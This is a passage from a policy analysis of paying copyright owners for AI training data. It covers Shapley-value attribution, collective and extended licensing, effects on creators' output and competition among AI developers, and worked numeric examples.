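The best-known formula for measuring contribution is the Shapley value, from game theory. It is the average amount a participant adds to a group, over every possible order in which the members could join. If *v*(group) is the value of a model trained on that group's works, an owner's share is the average of *v*(earlier owners plus this owner) − *v*(earlier owners).

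Suppose two newspapers and a medical journal supply training data to a developer. The newspapers' archives consist almost entirely of the same news agency reports. A model trained on one or both newspapers earns €60. A model trained on the journal alone earns €28, and one trained on the journal and at least one newspaper earns €100.

| Order of joining | First newspaper adds | Second newspaper adds | Journal adds |
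|---|---|---|---|
| First newspaper, second newspaper, journal | €60 | €0 | €40 |
| First newspaper, journal, second newspaper | €60 | €0 | €40 |
| Second newspaper, first newspaper, journal | €0 | €60 | €40 |
| Second newspaper, journal, first newspaper | €0 | €60 | €40 |
| Journal, first newspaper, second newspaper | €72 | €0 | €28 |
| Journal, second newspaper, first newspaper | €0 | €72 | €28 |
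| Average | €32 | €32 | €36 |

If each newspaper has 45 million words and the journal has 10 million, the three methods divide €100 as follows:

| Method | First newspaper | Second newspaper | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €33.33 | €33.33 | €33.33 |
| By volume | €45 | €45 | €10 |
| Shapley value | €32 | €32 | €36 |

A simpler method would be to remove one owner's work at a time and measure how much worse the model performs. If two newspapers can replace each other, this method would give both of them nothing. The Shapley value avoids this absurd result.

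It can also reward copying. If the second newspaper did not exist, the first would get €66 and the journal €34. A website that copied the first newspaper's archive could therefore take more than half of the newspaper's income, unless the organisation checked who owned the articles.

### Testing and costing the Shapley value

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose paying copyright owners each time a model generates something. They measure how likely the model would be to produce the same picture or text if it were trained on only some of the owners' works. The royalty is divided in proportion to each owner's Shapley value, which is the average amount that owner's works add to this measure across different combinations of owners. An owner with a negative value gets nothing.

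The researchers tested the method on small groups of copyright owners. One experiment used paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and another used logos from four brands. In each, the researchers took a model trained on other pictures and trained it further on different combinations of the four owners' works. The owner whose style a picture most resembled got the largest share. For text, they used a language model with 410 million parameters and five sources. When they evaluated a medical abstract, two collections of medical papers scored highest, Wikipedia contributed a little, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings scored below zero.

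These results are sensible, but the test was easy because a Rembrandt is easy to tell from a Monet, while two local newspapers may be almost indistinguishable. When the researchers asked for pictures unrelated to any of the owners, the four shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues see this as a strength, since nobody gets an undue share. But the formula divides the whole royalty even when the owners together contributed little, so the parties would still need another rule to set the royalty's size.

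Cost is a bigger obstacle. An exact calculation needs a separate model for every combination of owners, including one trained without any of their work. Three owners require 8 models and five require 32. If Kopinor's 23 member organisations each counted as one owner, the developer would need about 8.4 million models. At roughly $100,000 each, the estimated cost of training Mímir's base model, they would cost about $840 billion.

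Researchers can approximate the value by sampling some of the combinations, or by estimating contributions during a single training run. Wang and colleagues also suggest calculating shares for a small fraction of a service's transactions and scaling up. They still expect their method to work best with a few owners, because the share of a very small source would be tiny and partly random. Two years later, Wührl and colleagues called attribution for language models "still largely unsolved", partly because commercial developers don't disclose their training data.

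The choice of test matters as much as the formula. A distribution key based on the scores in the Mímir experiments would pay novelists nothing, because training on fiction lowered those scores. Novelists and newspapers would argue about benchmarks, much as Kopinor's members used to argue about survey categories.

Measurement could still help divide the money between broad types of work. An organisation might compare five types, such as news, textbooks, fiction, reference works and web pages, and then divide each type's share by volume. Training the 32 models needed for this comparison would cost about $3.2 million at Mímir's scale. That is a lot next to the $4.5 million a year that Norway's newspapers receive, but modest next to a frontier developer's licence fee. The results might not hold for a much larger model, however, and the developer would have to run the comparison or let someone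 else do it.

### Foreign and unclaimed money

Kopinor pays foreign authors through organisations in their own countries. Under one kind of agreement, the two organisations send each other the money they collect. Under another, each gives what it collects to its own members. The second kind saves paperwork and is fair enough when the two countries use about the same amount of each other's work.

AI licensing fees would probably be divided unevenly between countries. If a Norwegian and an American organisation each kept the fees it collected, most of the fees from American developers would stay in the United States. Norwegian authors would get only what developers paid in Norway, however much Norwegian text the American models had been trained on.

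For copying at universities, Kopinor holds back 5% of the money for foreign works to cover unidentified countries and countries with which it has no agreement, and gives each identified country at least 1%. Rough rules like these are acceptable when foreign works are a small part of the total, as they are in Norwegian schools. For a training collection drawn from works worldwide, they would determine where most of the money went.

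If nobody claims the held-back money within three years, Kopinor's board may spend it on international solidarity work or on promoting copyright, or give it to the member organisations. Unclaimed payments to individuals also go to the member organisations after three years, in proportion to what each received the year before. These rules keep the money in the creative professions, but the members gain when Kopinor fails to find a non-member. An AI licence could reduce this conflict by requiring an outside body to check the searches, or by requiring the collecting organisation to spend the money on the kind of author it failed to find.

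### Paying ten million authors

In the earlier example, a developer pays $50 million for ten million works. If the organisation keeps 5% and publishers get 30% of the rest, $33.25 million is left for authors. The table shows an equal division of this money, on the assumption that each payment costs $5 for checking the author's identity and bank details and sending the money.

| Number of authors | Payment per author | Total cost of paying them | Cost as a share of the authors' money |
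|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $332.50 | $0.5 million | 1.5% |
| 1 million | $33.25 | $5 million | 15% |
| 10 million | $3.33 | $50 million | 150% |

The organisation's 5% comes to $2.5 million, which would cover at most half a million payments, even if it had no other expenses. Paying ten million people would use up the entire licence fee.

Kopinor avoids such payments by setting a minimum of NOK 250, or about $25. It normally records smaller sums and pays an author once the total reaches the minimum. With ten million authors, each would have only about $10 after three years, when the first year's money expired. Unless they had income from other licences, none would ever be paid, and the whole $33.25 million a year would eventually go to the member organisations.

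Dividing by volume would help the authors who write the most. If 1% of the ten million wrote half the text, those 100,000 people would get $166 each, and the other 9.9 million would be due $1.68 each. Making the 100,000 larger payments would cost $0.5 million in total. The organisation could pay the first group individually and put the rest into a fund for grants, free software, the upkeep of public archives or similar uses. It should announce this before the licence starts, so that people who would rather withdraw their work than support a fund have time to do so.

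## Effects on the supply of works and training data

A fee for AI training can reward people for works that already exist or encourage them to make new ones. Economists call the existing works the stock and the new ones the flow. If an organisation pays a novelist for a book she published in 1998, the stock does not change. The payment adds to the supply of books only if it helps her write another or encourages other writers to start one.

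Peukert (2025), an economist at the University of Lausanne, argues in *The economics of copyright and AI* that policy should concentrate on the flow of new works. He wrote the analysis for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Historical evidence partly supports his view. When Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. Later extensions of copyright in existing works in Britain and the United States raised prices but led to little or no new work.

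New works matter to AI developers because old data lose value, though at very different speeds. In one experiment Peukert cites, a news recommendation system lost its whole advantage within a day and a half without new data on what readers clicked. Scientific papers stay useful for years.

### How artists have responded

DeviantArt, an online gallery, launched an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022 and by default included its members' art in the training data. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) collected the posting histories of 6,835 artists from January 2020 to December 2023. Lin excluded artists who used AI and compared digital artists, whose work the generator could imitate, with people who made jewellery, dolls and other crafts. After the launch, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works a month relative to the craft makers.

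Lin also followed 1,467 artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram. The digital artists among them did not post less on Instagram, so they had apparently kept making art but stopped showing some of it on DeviantArt. Two days after the launch, DeviantArt announced that it would exclude members' art from the training data by default, but the complaints continued. A right to refuse may not be enough to win back artists who already feel cheated.

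Peukert and four co-authors studied Unsplash, a stock-photo site that released 25,000 images for AI research in the summer of 2020. They compared contributors whose pictures were in the release with those whose pictures were not. According to Lin, an early version of the study found that contributors in the release cut their uploads by 40% and were more likely to leave the site, with professional and popular photographers reacting most. Peukert now reports a fall of roughly 20%, and says that the new pictures were less novel and varied. The 21% he uses in his own model covers only the further decline after August 2022, when AI image services had become available. Uploads had apparently already dropped by about a third by then.

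*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, by Huang, Fu and Ghose, found that artists became less active on the Chinese art platform Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on another Chinese art platform, Graffiti Kingdom, after it banned AI-generated art. A conference summary by the Marketing Science Institute puts the fall at more than 15% and describes the rise as temporary.

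Competition from AI images can also reduce supply. In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace began to accept AI-generated pictures, except in categories featuring real brands, because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025) used the branded categories as a comparison group, with a sample of about 3.3 million images in 1,841 small markets, each defined by a search term. In newer estimates from Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the output of images made without AI fell by 15%, the number of artists making them by 29% and their sales by 28%. Total sales on the site rose by 82%, so buyers were finding more images they wanted.

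The four studies measure different things, and DeviantArt and Lofter are places to show art, although Peukert describes all four as studies of stock-photo platforms with similar effects. A fee might persuade an artist who is withholding work in protest to share it again, but it would do much less for a photographer whose customers have switched to AI images, unless it replaced most of her lost sales.

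Some research is more reassuring. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* finds little evidence that earnings declined through 2023 for American artists in occupations exposed to AI. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) finds that AI increased orders and revenue on a creative marketplace, and that established creators kept most of the business. A theoretical paper, *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, concludes that AI can encourage people to make contributions that are harder to supply. Both empirical studies cover a period when AI models were far weaker than they are now.

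### From pictures to books and news

The effect also varies by type of picture. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* reports that after an image generator launched, illustrators uploaded fewer works to Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, but comic artists were less affected. Comics need a consistent style from panel to panel, which protected comic artists for a while. Kim and Jin add that illustrators cut back most if they drew characters from franchises for which AI users had posted a large number of pictures.

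Books and news differ even more from online photo sharing. A photographer can decide in seconds not to upload a picture, or to post it somewhere else. A novelist may be under contract and two years into a book, so any drop in the number of novels would appear much later. Most journalists are salaried, so AI would affect their output mainly through their employers' budgets.

The supply of training data can shrink even while newspapers keep publishing. A newspaper can't withhold its articles from the public without losing its readers, but it can block AI crawlers. MIT Media Lab's *The Data That Powers AI Is Disappearing Fast* reported that many of the most important web sources had restricted the use of their data.

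News could be more sensitive than photography if chatbots take readers away, but the early evidence is mixed. Peukert reports a study in which total traffic to American news sites stayed stable after Google added AI summaries to its search results. This evidence does not justify forecasting 20% fewer books or articles from a 20% drop in uploads.

### Who reserves their works

Peukert's figures on reservations come from his study with Shcherbakov and Dalaud of LAION, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures. About 2% of rightsholders had opted out of AI training, and 0.07% had opted in. Most of the reserved works belonged to a few owners, such as stock-photo websites.

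Even such a small percentage can change the mix of works that remains. Suppose a collection has a million pictures, of which 50,000 are professional photographs, and stock-photo sites reserve 20,000 of them. The collection loses only 2% of its pictures but 40% of its professional photographs, so holiday snaps and product pictures make up a larger share of the training data. Peukert warns that this can bias what a model produces, although counting reservations can't show by how much.

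He uses this to argue for a statutory licence, which rights holders could not refuse. But if a few companies own most of the reserved pictures, a developer can fill most of the gap by signing contracts with those companies.

An extended licence would bring reserved works back into training unless their owners also withdrew them. The same stock-photo companies are probably the most likely to withdraw, because they can sell their own licences. The remaining collection might therefore stay skewed in the same direction.

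### Peukert's model

Peukert built a model to compare the policies. It starts with the value of AI to its users:

A = D × σ^γ × μ^m

Here A is the most that any user would pay for AI, and D is the stock of works. Coverage, σ, is the share of the stock that developers can use. Freshness, μ, is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace outdated ones, and it cannot exceed 1. The exponents γ and m set how much missing works and outdated works matter, respectively.

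Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so a developer that loses 10% of the stock loses about 26% of the value. He assumes that 1.5% of the stock goes out of date each month. Without payment, creators produce 21% too few new works, a figure he takes from Unsplash. Freshness is then 0.79, and with m set at 0.5, the value of AI falls by about 11%.

AI firms pay creators a royalty r, which is a share of their sales S. An organisation collects the money and keeps a fraction τ as administrative overhead, which leaves a royalty pool of

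F = (1 − τ) × r × S

Peukert sets τ at 10%, the average for the European collective management organisations whose accounts he could find. The pool has to cover the cost of making the missing works.

The royalty also raises the price that users pay:

p = A × (1 − κ) ÷ (1 − κr)

The parameter κ measures competition between AI firms on a scale from 0 to 1. Peukert sets it at 0.988, which makes the price without a royalty only 1.2% of A. Most users therefore pay far less for AI than it is worth to them. He chose this value to match a survey estimate that American consumers gained about $97 billion a year from AI, and sales of about $2.25 billion. The sales figure is now well out of date.

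Total welfare is what consumers gain beyond the price they pay, plus AI firms' profits and creators' royalties, minus the cost of the additional works and the overhead.

| Policy | What developers can use | What creators get | Welfare per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Everything | A royalty set by an authority | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Works whose owners agree | A negotiated royalty | $84.6 billion |
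| Exception | Everything | Nothing | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | Works whose owners have not opted out | Nothing | $73.9 billion |

Peukert stresses that these figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice.

### Who gains, and why

Consumers do best under the statutory licence, gaining $96.7 billion, compared with $54.9 billion in the licensing market. AI firms also do better under it, with $2.3 billion instead of $1.3 billion. Creators do far better in the market, where they keep $32.2 billion after costs. They keep about $3 million under the statutory licence, because Peukert's authority sets the royalty just high enough to pay for the missing works.

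The licensing market does worse mainly because the royalty is so high. Overhead is 10% of royalties, so the $3.8 billion of overhead in Peukert's results implies royalties of about $38 billion. AI firms keep $1.3 billion, so royalties are about 97% of their sales. At that rate, almost every owner in the model agrees to take part, and hardly any works are missing from the training data. But AI costs more than twenty times as much as it would without a royalty, and about a quarter of users give it up.

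The same calculation puts the statutory royalty at about half of AI firms' sales. The royalty doubles the price, but only about 1% of users leave, because AI still costs them much less than it is worth to them. Peukert calls such a royalty modest. It is modest relative to consumers' gains, but few developers would consider half of their sales modest. If sales were ten times as high, a royalty of roughly a tenth of sales would raise the same amount.

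The totals also seem to contain a mistake. In the licensing market, consumers, firms and creators together end up with $88.4 billion, $3.8 billion more than the total Peukert reports. The difference equals the overhead, so he apparently subtracted it twice. Subtracting it once would put the statutory licence at $99.0 billion and the licensing market at $88.4 billion. The statutory licence would still lead, but by $10.6 billion instead of $14.2 billion.

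### What would change the ranking

The statutory licence comes out $19 billion ahead of the exception because it restores the missing works. Restoring them is worth about $21 billion before creation costs and overhead, and making them costs $2.2 billion. The $2.2 billion assumes a cost of $1.64 per work, which Peukert derives from an estimate for songs. If new works cost ten times as much, making them would cost $22 billion and use up the entire gain. A novel or a newspaper investigation costs far more than $1.64 to produce, although each is presumably also worth more to a developer than an average song.

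The ranking also changes if AI does not reduce the flow of new works. The royalty would then raise prices without adding any works, and a free exception would be best. Lin's evidence that artists left Instagram only weakly supports Peukert's case, because artists who post their work elsewhere have not stopped making it. Evidence that creators produce less overall, and would produce more if paid, would support it much better.

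New works may also matter less than he assumes. In Norway's Mímir experiments, training an existing model further on publishers' text made little difference. Recent news could still be valuable, since an older model cannot contain it, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using one value of m for every kind of work.

Peukert gives high overhead and weak competition as reasons to set the royalty near zero. If the authority tries to set the right royalty and misses, he would rather it be too high than too low, because a slightly excessive royalty raises prices a little, whereas one that is too low keeps works from being made.

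### An extended licence in the model

Peukert does not analyse an extended collective licence, but his results suggest roughly how it would compare with the options he does analyse. It would cover nearly as many works as a statutory licence, but the price would be negotiated and some rightsholders would withdraw their works.

The following estimates are inferred from his results, with the overhead counted once. They assume that withdrawals would reduce welfare by about 7%, the reduction he finds when he adds opt-outs to the exception.

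| Royalty under the extended licence | Nobody withdraws | About 2% withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| About half of sales, as under the statutory licence | $99 billion | $92 billion |
| About 97% of sales, as in the licensing market | $88 billion | $82 billion |

All four results are better than the $79.8 billion under the exception. As long as few people withdraw, the price affects welfare more than the withdrawals do. If the organisation used its strong bargaining position simply to maximise creators' income, welfare in Peukert's model would fall to $63.6 billion. The EU rule that tariffs must be reasonable is therefore important to the case for an extended licence.

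Under Peukert's coverage formula, the withdrawal of 10% of works would reduce the total benefit by almost half, and an extended licence would do worse than any of his four policies. A drop that large is hard to believe if works are withdrawn at random, particularly as Peukert cites research showing that additional data bring diminishing returns. It is more plausible if the withdrawn works are all of one kind and nothing else can replace them.

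The estimates also assume that developers pay for everything they use. In the EU, an extended licence for ordinary training would pay only rightsholders who had reserved their works. If those were 2% of all rightsholders, and mostly stock-photo companies, the money would do little to encourage new works from everyone else. Payments would also give more rightsholders a reason to reserve works that developers can currently use for free. Developers would then pay more for the same works, unless the payments led to new ones.

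The supply of new works also depends on how royalties are divided. In Peukert's model the royalty pool pays for new works, whereas a collective management organisation usually pays for existing ones, including those of dead authors. An organisation could support the creation of new works by paying more for recent ones, as Kopinor already does for newer books.

### When payment costs creators their customers

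Peukert's model has no market in which creators sell their works to the public. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) add one in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* and reach a much less encouraging result. They model a platform, similar to a stock-photo site, that sells both creators' works and the output of an AI model trained on those works.

The platform has two creators, one of whom makes better content. Customers have different tastes, and AI can match each customer's taste exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' works and another for AI content. If a creator leaves, the platform loses her training data.

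Without payment for training, the platform has to keep the price of creators' works low so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay. Once it pays creators a share of its AI revenue, she can afford to stay without selling anything, so the platform raises the price of creators' works and moves customers to AI.

The following example applies the model's rules to invented numbers. The creators' works have qualities of 0.6 and 0.8, the AI has a quality of 0.7, and creators receive half of the revenue that the platform shares. Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator 0.03 and the stronger one 0.04.

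| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of AI content | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Price of creators' works | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Customers who choose AI | 55% | 95% |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 13% | 0% |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 33% | 5% |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Platform's profit | 0.49 | 0.35 |
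| Consumers' gain beyond the price | 0.06 | Almost 0 |

Both creators earn more, although they lose most of their customers. The platform and its customers are worse off, but total welfare rises because more people get content that suits them exactly. As AI improves, the paid creators lose their remaining customers and earn still more from their data.

Luo and colleagues find that this can change if AI is hard to steer, because customers then go back to creators. In the main version, creators share the AI revenue equally. If the platform pays by contribution instead, a displaced creator whose data add little may not earn enough to stay.

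Peukert's model assumes that creators make too few works without payment, so the royalty improves the AI and consumers gain. In the model by Luo and colleagues, consumers lose from payment. The works already exist and both creators supply them with or without payment, so paying them doesn't improve the AI and mainly changes the price of the alternative.

This result applies best to a company that controls both prices. A frontier developer does not set the price of novels or newspaper subscriptions, so paying authors through an extended licence would not let it raise the price of their books. A stock-photo site or music streaming service that promoted its own AI content could raise the price of human works or make them harder to find. An organisation licensing such a company would need to consider the effect on its members' ordinary sales as well as the size of the AI fee.

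## Effects on competition among AI developers

The cost of training data affects competition between AI developers as well as creators' income. A developer that wants to buy its data usually has to sign a separate deal with each large owner. An extended collective licence would offer any developer the same works under one agreement. How much this would help newcomers depends on the tariff and on whether they would otherwise pay every owner or pay nobody.

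### Who has signed with whom

Rob Kelly, who writes the newsletter Media and the Machine, has tracked publicly known AI licensing deals since January 2023. The newsletter's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) listed 91 in June, and Kelly had logged 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). OpenAI had signed 24 of the 91, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. News accounted for 48 of the 91, music and audio for 16, and images and video for 12.

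A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. If he is roughly right, the public deals are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

The table lists some of the reported prices from *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker that the public relations outlet Everything-PR updated on 26 November. Only about one deal in five has a reported price, and in most cases the two parties have not both confirmed the terms.

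| Owner | Developer | Reported price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million |
| News Corp | OpenAI | About $50 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | $5–10 million |
| Publisher of the Times of India | OpenAI | About $5 million |
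| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million |

At these prices, a newcomer that wanted content from Reddit, News Corp, the New York Times, Axel Springer and the Financial Times would pay about $150 million a year. Few start-ups could afford that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than 800 times the annual bill. Owners might charge a small developer less, but the table includes only very large buyers.

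The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of four options for reforming copyright law, finds that most reported deals are between large rightsholders and large developers. Four American AI companies made all of the roughly 14 major deals in 2024 with content companies that had a British parent. The assessment does not put a monetary value on the options or choose between them, because the government considers the evidence too uncertain.

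An interviewee quoted by the Reuters Institute said OpenAI appeared to be signing one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. It has since become less selective. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* that OpenAI signed India's two largest newspaper groups in September. In November it signed two French media groups, having already signed Le Monde. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers still have a hard time because large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to find their work.

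Developers' licensing deals are also shifting away from training. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but Kelly now counts it as the emphasis in only 40–50% of deals. Much of the rest is for live access to content for answering users' questions. A collective licence limited to training would therefore leave a growing part of the market to bilateral deals.

### Do bilateral deals shut out rivals?

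Peukert, the economist who modelled licensing for the European Parliament, argues in the online magazine ProMarket that bilateral deals will leave fewer large publishers controlling the supply of content and fewer large AI firms controlling the demand for it. Negotiating, auditing and integrating a large content agreement takes specialised staff and capital, which small AI firms lack, and small creators cannot negotiate directly with AI companies.

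He also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. Creators who feel excluded put less of their work on the open web, so developers without deals have to train on older and narrower data. Their models get worse, and some of these developers leave the market. The remaining firms can then charge users more and pay owners less.

Exclusive deals would speed this up, but they seem uncommon. By June, Shutterstock had seven public deals, Wikimedia six and Reddit five. Condé Nast had already sold content to OpenAI and Amazon when it signed with Meta, a deal reported on 30 November in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). An owner can sell the same archive to many developers, so a buyer that wants exclusivity has to compensate the owner for the other sales the owner gives up. According to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*,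 Shutterstock reportedly earned more than $100 million by selling training data to five of the largest technology companies.

Peukert's broader point still holds, because an archive can be on sale to everyone at a price that only a few can pay. He also mentions volume discounts and early access, which can favour large buyers even without exclusive contracts. But his account is only a plausible forecast, because he does not measure how licensing deals have changed the number of competing developers.

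His remedy is a statutory or collective licence that gives every qualified developer access on the same terms, with larger firms paying more in total. He discloses that the collecting societies VG Wort and GEMA represent his own rights, and that news organisations, GitHub and Google, among others, have funded his research or supplied data for it.

### The same terms for a newcomer

An extended licence could achieve part of what Peukert wants. EU law already requires collective management organisations to license works on objective and non-discriminatory criteria, so an organisation that offered OpenAI a licence would need a good reason to refuse a comparable one to a start-up.

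A start-up would also save a lot on negotiation. In the earlier cost example, contracts with 110 large publishers cost $11 million in staff and legal time, before any licence fees. That is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 55% of a $20 million one. Once an organisation has negotiated a standard agreement with its first customer, a later customer might pay a lawyer $50,000 to check it, or 0.25% of the smaller budget.

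Smaller companies have been among the first to use collective arrangements. In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group with about 2,200 member publishers, reached a deal with the AI company Bria that members can choose to join. Bria splits its revenue equally with the publishers and divides their share according to how often its customers use their content. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective in November. The collective pays publishers for content used in AI search. Both arrangements are voluntary and mainly concern live answers, so they are only indirect evidence about an extended licence for training.

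Rightsholders can withdraw their works from an extended licence, which limits how much it can equalise developers' access to training data. News Corp could withdraw its newspapers and keep licensing them to OpenAI and Meta for $50 million a year from each. A start-up relying on the extended licence would get small publishers' works cheaply, but not the Wall Street Journal. The licensing organisation could discourage withdrawals by paying more for the most valuable works, but this would raise the price for every customer.

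### One seller and a few buyers

An extended licence would also concentrate the supply of works, because one organisation would negotiate for a whole field. Economists call a market with one seller and one buyer a bilateral monopoly. Neither side can deal with anyone else, so the price can fall anywhere between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay.

Suppose a developer would earn $100 million a year from a model trained on an organisation's works, and $40 million from one trained only on works it can use for free. The developer would pay up to $60 million for the licence. The organisation needs $3 million for administration, and its members expect to lose $12 million in sales because some buyers will use the model instead, so it would accept no less than $15 million.

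Any price between $15 million and $60 million leaves both sides better off. Splitting the gain equally would put the price at $37.5 million. If the organisation's members are short of money and the developer can wait, the price will probably be closer to $15 million.

The range changes with the alternatives:

| What the developer can do without the licence | What it would earn | Most it would pay | Range for a deal |
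|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on works it can use for free | $40 million | $60 million | $15–60 million |
| Train on all the works abroad, with a 10% risk of paying $200 million in damages | $80 million | $20 million | $15–20 million |
| Train on all the works for free under an exception | $100 million | Nothing | No deal |

The second row resembles the position of an American frontier developer. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic defends its use of training data as fair use in its prospectus but warns investors about copyright liability. A start-up might have the same legal arguments, but a $200 million judgment would bankrupt it. Legal uncertainty therefore favours rich firms even before anyone has to buy a licence.

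The organisation would face several large developers and could license the same works to all of them. Having to treat them equally would make it more reluctant to cut its price, because a $10 million discount for one of three similar developers would cost it $30 million in total. Each developer would also have a reason to wait for another to negotiate first. Most respondents to an EU questionnaire reported that developers were already unwilling to enter talks with collective management organisations, according to replies seen by MLex.

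The organisation's strong bargaining position could help authors, who have less power when they negotiate alone. The UK government notes that a market dominated by a few large developers can reduce rightsholders' negotiating power. But a price that suits both the organisation and a frontier developer can still be ruinous for a newcomer. The frontier developer might prefer a flat $40 million fee for everyone to a $35 million fee with discounts for small firms, if the flat fee kept out a promising rival.

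### Three developers under the same tariff

A tariff can be harder for some developers to pay than for others, even when its terms are non-discriminatory. The next table applies four tariffs to three invented developers. One developer makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and earns nothing from them. One of the tariffs is a flat fee close to what Norway's National Library pays for newspapers.

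| Annual tariff | Start-up with revenue of $10 million | Open-weight developer with no model revenue | Frontier developer with revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1% of revenue | $100,000 | $0 | $200 million |
| 1% of revenue, but at least $20,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $200 million |
| 1% of revenue, but at most $5 million | $100,000 | $0 | $5 million |

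The flat fee takes half of the start-up's revenue but only 0.025% of the frontier developer's, so it would keep most small firms out of the market and barely affect a frontier developer. A revenue share burdens the start-up much less, because the start-up pays little until it has customers.

The capped tariff can hurt small firms that are catching up with larger rivals, even though it appears to favor small firms. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay the maximum of $5 million, or 1% of its revenue, while a rival forty times its size would pay the same amount. Volume discounts would have a similar effect.

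Existing deals include both lump-sum and pay-per-use payment. Digiday reports that the chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc. described its lump-sum deal with OpenAI as "all you can eat" and Microsoft's pay-per-use model as "a la carte". Paying by use suits a small company that needs content for live answers. Training is harder to price this way because a developer needs a lot of text before it can sell anything.

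### Open-weight models

Because the 1% tariff is a share of revenue, a developer would owe nothing for a model it released for free. That seems right for a university, but it would give a large company an advantage over a start-up that has to pay. The large company could release a free model to attract customers to its advertising or cloud services.

Basing the fee on a company's total revenue would close that gap. But Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, and a collecting organisation would struggle to show that 1% of the total reflects the value of licensed text. A fee based on the amount of training text, with a discount for companies below a certain total revenue, would be easier to defend. Open Future has proposed exempting open models.

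The organisation could also charge companies that sell access to an open-weight model. Suppose a non-profit spends $1 million training a model, and a cloud company earns $50 million by running it for customers. At 1% of revenue, the cloud company would pay $500,000. The non-profit would have to include this condition in its terms for users, much as Norway's National Library restricts news services. It would be difficult to know who had downloaded the model and what they earned from it.

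Open-weight developers need broader permission than companies that keep their models on their own servers. If courts treat memorised text as a copy, every download of a model could make another copy. A licence that covered training but not distribution would then be of little use to open-weight developers.

Many start-ups adapt existing models instead of training their own. If a licence led developers to stop releasing open-weight models, these start-ups would depend more on the companies that sell access to closed ones.

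### Does any duty to pay favour rich firms?

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a brief for the Brussels think tank the Lisbon Council, defends the EU's current text and data mining exception. Meta paid for the research. Biga warns that a universal duty to get permission would give too many owners a veto, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. He also argues that early mandatory fees could stifle the industry before it earns enough to pay anyone.

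Biga estimates that the exception with reservations would preserve €942 billion of potential additional economic output in the EU by 2035, compared with a rule requiring developers to get permission first. Biga assumes that requiring permission would slow AI development substantially, which is one of the main points in dispute.

An extended licence would avoid most of the anticommons problem, because only authors who withdraw keep a veto. His objection to early fees would still apply.

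Others also argue that a licensing requirement would hurt small firms. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that European start-ups such as Mistral rely on the exception, and that only the largest companies could afford licence fees if legislators narrowed it. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks that a rigid licensing requirement would raise transaction costs and entrench incumbents. The UK government also expects a requirement to favour the best-funded firms, but it adds that the effects would depend on the kind of deals people make, including whether they use collective licensing.

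Much of the disagreement comes from comparing licensing with different alternatives. Peukert compares a common licence with a market of bilateral deals, in which a newcomer might have to pay $150 million a year. Biga compares compulsory permission with an exception that costs developers nothing unless an owner objects. A 1% tariff would cost the hypothetical start-up $100,000, which is far better for it than bilateral deals and somewhat worse than the exception.

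In the EU today, an extended licence for ordinary training would mostly replace bilateral deals for reserved works, so setting the fee at a moderate share of revenue would probably help newcomers. If legislators abolished the exception and made developers pay for everything, small firms would have to pay for works they now get free.

Where developers train their models could affect competition more than the licence rate does. If a Danish start-up has to pay for training in Denmark while a larger American rival trains in Texas and sells to the same customers, only the start-up pays the fee. The UK government sees a similar risk for small British developers, who may find it harder than large American ones to move their training abroad.

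Britain already requires permission for most commercial training, and the UK government knows of no frontier model trained in a British data centre. The share of notable AI models made by UK-based companies fell from about 11% in 2010–2014 to none in 2025. Computing capacity and energy costs could also explain the decline, so it does not show that copyright was the cause. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026) summarises a report that likewise gives more weight to shortages of skills, computing capacity and energy than to copyright. Copyright Agency, which sells licences, has an interest in that conclusion.

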